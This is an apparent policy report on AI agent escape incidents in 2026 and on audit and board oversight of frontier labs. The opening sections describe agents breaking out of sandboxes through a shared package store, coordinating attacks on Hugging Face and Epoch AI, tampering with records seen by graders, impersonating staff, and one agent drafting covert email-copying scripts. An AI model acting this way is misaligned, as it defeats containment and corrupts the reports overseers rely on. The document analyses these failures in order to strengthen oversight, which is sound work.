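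### Why so many barriers failed together

The agents used the package store to get software, communicate with each other and get out of their sandboxes. Many of them also used the same login for it. Controls that looked separate on a diagram therefore depended on one service, a clear case of common-cause failure. OpenAI has since removed the store from the environment and added separate network controls around the sandboxes and the wider group of servers.

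OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, and its staff had already received a valid alert in June and decided not to stop.

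The standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products might also have helped. In preliminary experiments, they cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But such a reduction helps less when agents share what they find. If each agent's chance of breaking out fell from 10% to 0.1%, at least one in a group of 1,000 would still probably succeed, and it could then post instructions for the others.

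The models' alignment was a weak barrier. METR found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% joined in anyway. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few agents refused to take part, so their training had some effect, but their refusals did not stop the others.

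No agent alerted a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered doing so, and these typically reasoned that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. A reporting channel would be easy to provide, but nobody knows whether agents this determined would use it honestly.

The agents also tried to falsify their own records to fool the grader. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made the record of its actions inaccurate, all of them small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. If agents can alter the record, it is unreliable for everyone who uses it later, including auditors.

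METR's own evidence has a related weakness. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and almost all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR warns that its AI helpers made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably. The messages, OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's findings largely agree, so the broad facts don't depend on the AI analysis alone. The figures about what motivated individual agents are much less certain.

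A company can't be sure it has shut down a model unless it knows everywhere the model is running. Even shutting down the research model took OpenAI two attempts. Its teams reported by 23 July that they had stopped all work using that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

### Other escapes

The models needed less ingenuity in Anthropic's cases. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

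TechRadar distinguishes between cases in which models exploited flaws to escape and cases in which configuration errors gave models internet access, even though testers had told them they were in a simulation. Better alignment offers limited protection against such errors, because a well-behaved model that believes every target is fictional may attack a real one.

The organisations that check AI companies can also fail to contain agents. Meta and Google both had such cases in tests run by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. OpenAI had also disclosed cases in outside testing environments. It later clarified that incidents involving Irregular and Britain's AISI were separate from the July attack, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. In AISI's own study, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according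 to Cross's *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (2026).

The slowest notification concerned an Australian Medicare portal, which an agent accessed on 18 June. The company responsible learned of the access in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened.

OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, after strengthening its sandboxes. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got past a filter on outgoing traffic and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and soon announced a much wider pause. AP linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites, so the September escape may not have been the only reason.

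In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents the deliberately impossible task of obtaining the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist. FrontierMath is a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which draws on reporting by BleepingComputer, says the instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up. On 20 October, about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and private records.

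Epoch noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. Over three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made more than 200 attempts to reach the records. Some impersonated staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, some agents recognised the substitution and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not independently confirm this. Because of the instructions the agents were given, the experiment is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, but an impatient customer could easily write similar instructions.

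The table compares the cases in which the cause and the response are clearest.

| Incident | Control that was missing or failed | Who noticed | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Isolation that depended on one shared service; monitors of reasoning not running | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days from break-in to identification | Training pause, wider monitoring, staff moved to security and alignment |
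| Anthropic's three cases, from April | Internet left open in supposedly closed tests | Anthropic | Three to four months from the earliest tests to disclosure | Outside cyber tests halted, riskier training paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Filter on outgoing traffic | OpenAI | Public within five days | Training, testing and other use with tools paused for its most capable models |
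| Trajectory Labs' agents at Epoch AI, 20 October | Separation between the experiment and a live website | Epoch AI | Public by 16 November | Experiment moved to a local copy, then direct access blocked |

A different kind of case became public on 18 November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that, after a reset of its context (the text it was working from), an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was caused by training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack an agent. If so, a safety measure created a new danger, and a company would have to retest the whole model after adding such a measure.

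### What the cases have in common

Most of these agents were in tests or training, where companies often use weaker safeguards than in their products. Turning off filters makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but a test may then give an unreleased model a hacking task and a very large budget of computing time, without the protections of an ordinary customer's chatbot. Tests therefore need stronger isolation than products do. OpenAI's research model was never intended for release, so a company that waited until launch to apply its strictest controls would never have applied them to such a model.

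Outsiders also noticed some of the most serious activity first. Hugging Face and Epoch AI have technical staff who can recognise an automated intrusion, but a dentist's office or a small charity might not notice one. Some incidents have therefore probably gone undetected, as Anthropic's discovery of months-old cases also suggests.

The use of shared suppliers is harder to judge. Several developers used Irregular, perhaps because few companies can do this work. But a mistake in one contractor's test environment could expose several developers' models to the internet, and each developer might assume that the contractor had checked the connection. OpenAI reported the flaws in its package store to JFrog, which makes the software, because other companies could be running it too.

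### Unchecked controls or outgrown ones?

One reading of these incidents is that the companies had adequate controls but did not check them. OpenAI had monitors but left them off. Its staff saw the message board in May and again in June. Anthropic's tests had open connections that someone could have found by trying them. On this reading, the Accord's later layers are the right remedy, because an internal team or an outside auditor would look for such gaps.

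But the Accord measures controls against what the company intended, and OpenAI had not intended to run its reasoning monitors on these tests, so their absence would not have counted as a failure. OpenAI did intend to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, and from late May they were reaching both the internet and each other. Anyone who checked this in June and had the authority to stop the runs could probably have prevented the attack.

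OpenAI already had bodies resembling some of the Accord's layers. It describes its internal Safety Advisory Group and a board-level Safety and Security Committee as part of its established governance. Creating such bodies evidently doesn't ensure that an on-call engineer's warning reaches them.

The other reading is that the models have become too capable for this kind of control. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got through it by finding previously unknown flaws. After the rebuild on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, and an inspector who looked that afternoon could have truthfully reported that the repair worked. About 35 hours after the last of these attempts, an agent reached the internet again. Annual audits, and even weekly ones, are too infrequent to keep up with changes this fast.

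Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes the second view. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

The evidence from July fits the first reading better, because competent checking can fix the failures it revealed. Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access, and the agents hardly tried to hide from people. Their reasoning was open enough for a monitor to catch, and staff had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in.

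The same advantages may not be there next time. Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor, and the September escape happened after OpenAI had hardened its defences. No outside body has publicly confirmed that the repairs address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether they do, in inquiries that could take weeks or months.

The Accord's checking layers would help against such models only if the checks ran about as fast as the agents do. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its sandboxes continuously, which could expose a new route within hours. Someone with the power to stop the run would still have to be on duty, and be willing to stop it while the cause was unclear.

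## Who inside the company checks that the controls work?

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff learned things about the agents' message board that did not reach the leaders who had to respond a week later. The Accord's second and fourth layers could help such a finding reach the board. An internal team tests the controls, and an independent committee of the board hears what the team found. Neither layer is much use alone, because the team would have nobody to appeal to when a manager ignores it and the committee would know only what managers choose to tell it.

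Most large companies already have a similar function called internal audit, the third line of the three lines model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces internal audit to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. Strictly, the term means a permanent unit that reports to the board instead of to the executives, though people often use it for any check a company runs on itself.

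### How an internal audit works

Suppose a company has promised that staff will respond to every severe alert from its agent monitor within 30 minutes. The auditor first lists this control, who is responsible for it, and what record would show that it worked. She then checks the past year's log of 400 severe alerts and finds that staff responded late to 20. Auditors call these failures exceptions.

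Next she asks why. Perhaps all 20 came at night, when one engineer was covering two systems. She agrees on a repair and a deadline with the manager, then tests the control again after the deadline. If the night shift still has only one engineer, she reports this to the board committee herself rather than leaving it to the manager.

Auditors often test only a sample. If 20 of the 400 responses were late, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 27% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 4% of the time. A program can easily check all 400 response times, so sampling matters more for questions that need judgement, such as whether staff were right to dismiss an alert as false.

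The log may leave out the most important cases, so an auditor should also examine some alerts that staff classed as minor. OpenAI's alert of 19 July, for instance, may not have looked severe at first.

Gomez and colleagues describe three levels that an auditor can examine. The first is the model, for example whether its safety tests reflect how it really behaves. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring. The third is the company's governance, including who approves a release. Governance audits are the cheapest because they consist largely of interviews and document review, and their findings stay true the longest.

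Documents can be badly misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but had not repaired flaws it knew about. An AI company's new team could likewise spend its first year on organisation charts and find no problems. It would learn more by tracing how all three levels handle one danger, such as an agent escaping its sandbox.

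High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. They suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents, and rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. A six-week review begun on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff understood the message board, would have ended on 8 August, almost four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor is therefore unlikely to stop an attack in progress, but might have discovered months earlier that the on-call staff had no rule for when to stop a test.

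The Accord's first deadlines leave little time for formal audits, which often take several weeks. So at the board meetings planned for January 2027, most committees will probably see a plan for future audits and few results.

### Why the safety researchers can't do it

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies need internal auditors because the many staff who already work on safety are badly placed to judge their own work. The people who develop a model often run many of its safety tests, and they have strong reasons to want it finished. They may play down a worrying result without realising it, or fail to test for a danger that none of them has thought of.

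Schuett also sees a problem for the board, because its non-executive directors work part-time and depend on the executives for information. The executive in charge of risk can tell these directors how large the risks are, but they also need someone to tell them how far to trust that estimate. In his account, this is the main job of the head of internal audit.

Court testimony in 2026 described a claim that an internal auditor could have checked. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said he had not been telling the truth. This is one witness's account, given in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who runs a competitor, but an auditor could have settled the matter quickly by asking the lawyers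 for their written clearance.

Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may be afraid to tell the research lead who wants to release it. An auditor doesn't work for the research lead, and can take the concern to the board without confidential details leaving the company.

Schuett names three limits of internal audit. It slows work down, and if auditors had found flaws in the risk assessment for GPT-4, the release might have slipped by weeks or months. Senior managers can capture the auditors through informal pressure, even when the auditors are independent on the organisation chart. The benefits also depend on who does the auditing, and few candidates know both AI and auditing, so he suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

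None of these seems a good reason to do without internal audit. Some friction is necessary, because a check that could never delay anything would be useless. Capture is more serious, and it is one reason to have outside auditors as well. Studies from other industries that Schuett cites link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but these are mostly associations, and companies that are well run for other reasons may also be the ones that pay for good auditors.

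To stay independent, the team must not build the controls. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before anyone who joins from a safety team audits a control they recently helped design. The Accord is unhelpful here because it makes the internal team responsible for ensuring both that the controls work and that "any issues are remediated". If the team repairs a broken monitor, it will later have to judge its own repair. It would be safer for the engineers to repair the monitor and for the team to confirm that the repair worked.

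A company can also use outside reviewers. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who hires specialists for particular reviews, such as an attack on a sandbox. The specialists add skills and credibility, while the most sensitive material can stay with the internal head. Restricting access this way limits how many people a spy could usefully bribe, but it also limits what the specialists can establish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's analysis of whether its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on answers to detailed questions about the analysis's assumptions and did not inspect much of the sensitive evidence.

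If a company hired the same firm to staff its internal team and serve as its external auditor, the Accord's second and third layers would in practice be a single layer.

### What the board committee needs

Suppose the head of audit tells the committee that the monitor was switched off during a third of last month's riskiest tests, and the chief executive wants to release the model on Tuesday. A committee that only receives reports can only record its concern in the minutes. To act on the finding, it needs members whose jobs don't depend on the chief executive, someone who can explain whether it is serious, private meetings with the auditors, and the power to delay the release.

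American law already gives the audit committees of listed companies most of these things. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after large accounting scandals, an audit committee must consist of independent directors. It appoints and pays the outside financial auditor, can hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and must give employees a confidential way to raise accounting concerns. The Accord does not specify a budget or advisers for its committee.

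Directors can also get too much information, since several groups will report to the committee. Schuett warns that uncoordinated reports can give directors "assurance fatigue" and still miss important risks, and he recommends combined reports where appropriate. But a combined report might hide disagreements that the directors ought to discuss, such as when the outside auditor thinks a sandbox is weak and the internal team disagrees.

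Power over releases alone is also too narrow, because the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. The committee would need a say in training and testing too, at least for the riskiest work.

### OpenAI's committee

On paper, OpenAI comes closest to this design. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI set out the committee's powers in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), who in return did not object to its corporate restructuring. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security,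 which could well include testing.

When the company's directors or the committee's members decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings. Unlike the Accord, the memorandum can be interpreted by a court, since disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

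Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Its requests for more data also caused delays at other times, and he said it met no pushback. OpenAI has published little about when or why this happened, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee caught serious problems or asked for a few more days.

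The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The coalition also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. If nobody did, the committee would have had no reason to halt work, even if it had a strong power to do so.

Another weakness is that most of the committee's members help run the company they oversee, because they also sit on its board. In 2025, three of the four sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company (Fortune, 2025). *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) lists a condition that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year. The OpenAI Foundation seems to have met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul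 Christiano, an alignment researcher, as a director. He will observe the company's board but not be a member of it.

Christiano also joined the committee, adding to its technical knowledge. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. A short public account of each delay would be a good start towards meeting that standard.

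### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance and can elect and remove some of its directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they would have to act through the directors they choose.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing describe these directors as a majority of the board, but that majority includes one director the trust can't choose alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee has to consent, and the founders are expected to control that committee. In a dispute with the founders,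 the trust can therefore count on only three seats.

The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names one of them, Daniela Amodei, as both president and board chair. She sits on the nominating committee too, so an executive helps choose the directors who oversee executives. Stock exchange rules would normally prevent this, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

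The same report identifies a safety and risk committee, which is the obvious candidate for the Accord's fourth layer. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, and Narasimhan has presumably seen regulators delay a product. But they don't have backgrounds in AI research, so they will need technical advisers who don't report to the people whose work the committee is judging.

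### Founders who can outvote everyone

The other signatories could create a new committee or give the task to an existing one. Every company listed on an American stock exchange needs an audit committee, although newly listed companies have some time to complete theirs. Audit committee members usually know more about accounting than about AI agents. The table shows which committee could take on the task at each company and who has power over its members.

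| Company | Committee that has or could take the role | Who has power over its members |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board, most of which also sits on the company's board |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | The trust and the founders, who must agree on the seventh director |
| Google | Audit committee of its parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with roughly half of the votes |
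| Meta | Audit committee or privacy committee | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of the votes |
| Nvidia | Audit committee | Ordinary shareholders, since Jensen Huang owns only a few per cent |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Audit committee | Elon Musk |

Rules on independence mostly cover whether a director has a job or business ties with the company, not whether the director could defy the founder and keep the seat. At Meta, a director who delayed a model against Zuckerberg's wishes could meet every test of independence and still be voted off the board at the next election. SpaceX's recent stock market listing also concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

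Other shareholders can do little about this. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Founder control can also help safety, since a founder who wants to delay a risky model needn't fear investors. Anthropic's structure relies partly on this idea. But this protection lasts only while the founders put caution first, and an independent committee is most useful when they don't.

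### The order against Facebook

Meta, one of the signatories, has already had to build a very similar set of layers. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced a $5 billion penalty against the company, then called Facebook, for breaking an earlier privacy order. The company also accepted a new 20-year order, which took effect in April 2020. That order concerned privacy, not AI, so the comparison below is an analogy.

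| | FTC order | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | A privacy programme, with a review of every new or changed product before launch | Internal controls on frontier models |
| Internal check | Compliance officers whom only the board's privacy committee can remove | An internal team with no stated protection |
| Outside check | An assessor whom the FTC can approve or remove | An auditor or evaluator with no government approval |
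| Board | An independent privacy committee whose members only a supermajority can remove | An independent committee, with no rule on removal |
| Personal responsibility | The chief executive certifies compliance and can face penalties for a false certificate | None |
| Enforcement | The FTC and the courts | None |

The order limited Zuckerberg's control. He couldn't dismiss the compliance officers on his own, and an independent nominating committee chose the members of the privacy committee. The assessor reported to the privacy committee every quarter and had to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers said.

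In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had nevertheless failed to comply fully. It said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, and of misrepresenting how much private data some app developers could obtain. The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and to stop it launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied.

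Meta called this a political stunt and went to court. In November 2023, a federal judge declined to stop the FTC from reopening the order, and in March 2024 another refused to halt the proceeding while Meta challenged it as unconstitutional. Neither ruling decided whether the FTC's allegations were true.

Meta's case doesn't prove that the kind of layers the Accord calls for don't work, even though Meta had all of them and the FTC still found fault. Much of the conduct involving children and app developers dated from before the order took effect, so it is weak evidence about the new structure. The assessor's findings are better evidence, and they are mixed. The privacy programme had serious gaps despite a board committee and compliance officers, but the assessor found the gaps, and a regulator with the power to act learned of them.

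Under the Accord, a similar finding could go no further than the board. The signatories can't give themselves a regulator, but they could copy other parts of the order without waiting for Congress. A company could give the board committee sole power to dismiss the head of its internal team, and require its chief executive to sign a public statement each quarter that the controls had worked. A founder with a majority of the votes could also support a charter change that would make the committee's members harder for anyone, including the founder, to remove.

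## What can an outside auditor establish?

An outside assessor found the gaps in Meta's privacy programme, and the FTC could remove an assessor it didn't trust. Under the Accord's third layer, companies also bring in an outsider, but each company picks its own and may choose either an auditor or an evaluator, who do different jobs.

An auditor and an evaluator can each miss a problem that the other would find at once. An auditor who checks the list of copies of a model's weights against the list of approvals might find that every copy was approved, even though the model readily explains how to make a nerve agent. An evaluator might spend a week testing the model's refusals and praise them without learning that the weights are stored on an unguarded server.

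Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that the leading developers need outsiders to verify their claims and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes such audits, and some of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if companies took the advice. The paper is still the most detailed account of what such an audit would involve.

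Auditors also distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness. Suppose a company requires staff to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet. The design is sound, but if an engineer lets one such test continue, the control has failed in operation. A control can also operate as intended but be badly designed. A filter may block all 500 addresses on its list all year and still be useless, because an agent can contact an address that isn't on the list.

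### The certificates companies already have

AI companies often point to security reports and certificates that business customers know from other software. The most common one in the United States is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is required. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

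The other two come from international standards bodies. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how it manages AI.

| | What it supports | What it leaves out for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The controls in the described system worked during the period | Systems outside the description; what the model can or will do |
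| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company has a working process for finding and treating security risks | Whether the controls would stop a particular attacker, such as a foreign state |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has policies, roles and impact assessments for its AI | Any limit on dangerous ability; whether safeguards withstand attack |

Security audits such as SOC 2 help a hospital judge whether a supplier looks after its data, but they are much less useful for deciding whether an AI agent can escape. The company defines the system that a SOC 2 auditor examines, and may reasonably limit it to the product it sells. A report with that scope could have been accurate for OpenAI throughout July 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a research environment, which the report would not have covered.

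Newer schemes add technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and a body called AIUC that pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly tests of AI agents. This clearly improves on a yearly visit, but a control can still fail between tests, as OpenAI's rebuilt package store did in less than two days.

### Following one control through an audit

Suppose a company has told its board that agents in its hacking tests can't reach the internet. The auditor first has to turn this into a claim more specific than "internet access is restricted," so that evidence could prove it false. A usable criterion would be that no program in a test environment can send data outside the company, either directly or through another service, and that staff stop the run within 30 minutes if one does. The words "through another service" matter most, because OpenAI's agents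 had no direct connection in July and got out through shared software.

She then examines the design by listing every service the test machines can contact and checking the firewall's actual settings to see whether each service can contact the internet. If any can, the design has a hole, and she can report it on the first day, whatever the logs show.

To judge operating effectiveness, the auditor needs a complete list of the runs in some period. The company gives her a list of 2,000 from the last quarter. Before using it, she compares it with records of computer use, because a run missing from the list cannot appear in her sample. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting when it is done systematically. It is technically hard, and in lighter audits they expect auditors to accept the company's figures without checking them.

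The auditor draws 60 runs at random. For each one, she retrieves the network settings at the start, any later changes, the traffic log and the alerts. A screenshot of the current firewall settings would be poor evidence about a run in August. She also wants logs that the agents couldn't edit, since some of OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their actions.

These records show what happened, but not what an agent could have done. So the auditor starts an ordinary run and has a harmless program inside it try to contact a server she controls. Then a team of skilled hackers, using a model at least as capable as those the company tests, spends two weeks looking for a way out. This is an evaluation rather than an audit, and the control needs both.

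Of the 60 runs in the sample, 59 had no route to the internet. For the other run, an engineer had used an old template that opened a connection for installing software, and nobody had closed it. The auditor records an exception and asks how many more runs used the template. The company finds 14 more, and she searches the traffic logs of all 15 for anything that got out.

Deleting the template would fix the immediate problem. A block further out in the network, which no template can override, would also protect against later mistakes by engineers. The company could add a program that attempts an outside connection before each run and cancels the run if the connection succeeds. A month later, the auditor repeats the live test and draws a new sample from the runs since the fix.

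The auditor's report should state that the control did not work throughout the quarter and that it works now. The company would probably prefer to publish only the second finding.

### What can 60 clean runs prove?

Suppose instead that all 60 runs had been clean. If a fraction *p* of all runs fail, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a control fails 5% of the time, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

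| Clean runs in the sample | Failure rate that 95% confidence rules out | Failures that could remain in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Above 14% | Up to about 14,000 |
| 60 | Above 4.9% | Up to about 4,900 |
| 300 | Above 1% | Up to about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | Up to about 100 |

A 5% error rate may be tolerable for expense claims, but it isn't for agents with hacking skills, because one agent that escapes can leave instructions for the rest. A single failure in the sample also weakens the conclusion more than people tend to expect. With 59 clean runs and one failure, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 7.7%.

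The auditor in the example was rather lucky, because a random sample of 60 runs from 2,000 misses all 15 bad ones about 63% of the time. She could improve her chances without a bigger sample by considering how such failures arise. If the 2,000 runs came from eight templates, she should sample runs from all eight, since 60 runs from the same few templates mostly repeat the same information.

The more serious limitation is that random sampling suits scattered, careless errors but can miss a single gap that an agent stuck on an impossible exercise may search for. If one of the firewall's 5,000 settings is wrong, an auditor who checks 60 at random has a 1.2% chance of finding it, but an agent that tries all 5,000 routes will find it. A clean sample is therefore evidence about ordinary runs, and only the live attack provides evidence about an agent that is trying to escape.

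Even the live attack doesn't produce a failure rate. If the hackers find no way out in two weeks, the auditor has learned only that escape is hard for that team with that model in that time. With a stronger model, the team may find a way out in an afternoon. The auditor's report should name the model used, so that the company knows to repeat the test when a stronger one is available.

### Four levels of assurance

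An audit is easier to trust when readers know how much the auditor had to accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. They range from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor should be able to detect active deception by the company.

| Level | Time | Access, added to the level above | Can catch | Can miss |
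|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; documents that don't match practice |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, safety cases, past incidents, interviews across the company | Sloppiness, broken rules, favourable results picked from many | Hidden training runs, skilled fraud, problems outside the sample |
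| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and their weights, internal safety messages, any system or employee | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or the chips |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

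They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels infeasible, but guessed that if significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

By these descriptions, the audit of blocked internet access needs at least AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can send the model thousands of questions but may never see the test network or its logs. The Accord doesn't say how deep its assessments must go. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December and convenes its board committee a month later could have, at best, an AAL-1 result by that meeting.

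Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the top levels. A million dollars is a little over 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4, and the signatories have since become much richer. Companies have more reason to worry about leaks than about cost, since every outsider with deep access is another person for a spy to approach. Auditors can work on the company's premises and computers, with the most sensitive files open to only one or two of them. Firms considering a merger already examine each other's secrets this way.

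A deep audit can still mislead if it covers the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from an accurate finding about one part of it. For example, she may approve the public chatbot while a more dangerous research model runs on the same computers. She may also approve a configuration that engineers have since changed by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter.

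Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse when one of them changes. Slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a release, might need a deep review once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor the settings that change daily. This would partly address the concern in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. But a certificate might then expire within weeks, which customers used to an annual report may find hard to accept.

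### What outsiders have been able to examine

At the start of 2026, practice fell well short of this. Evaluators mostly sent questions to a model through the same kind of connection that customers use. They rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Brundage and colleagues report that some companies updated a model partway through a test, or quietly substituted a weaker version when their servers were busy. An evaluator in that position can't be sure which model produced the results.

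METR had some of the best access. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage analysis, METR read the unredacted version and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This kind of check is easy for a company to allow and addresses the obvious suspicion that redactions hide something important. In assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also considered the company's private expectations for its next models. But these pilots still depended on private assurances from the companies and very few staff interviews. METR later received far more transcripts for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it had no mandate to assess the safeguards.

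Governments have tested models too. Before Astra's release, Britain's AISI tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

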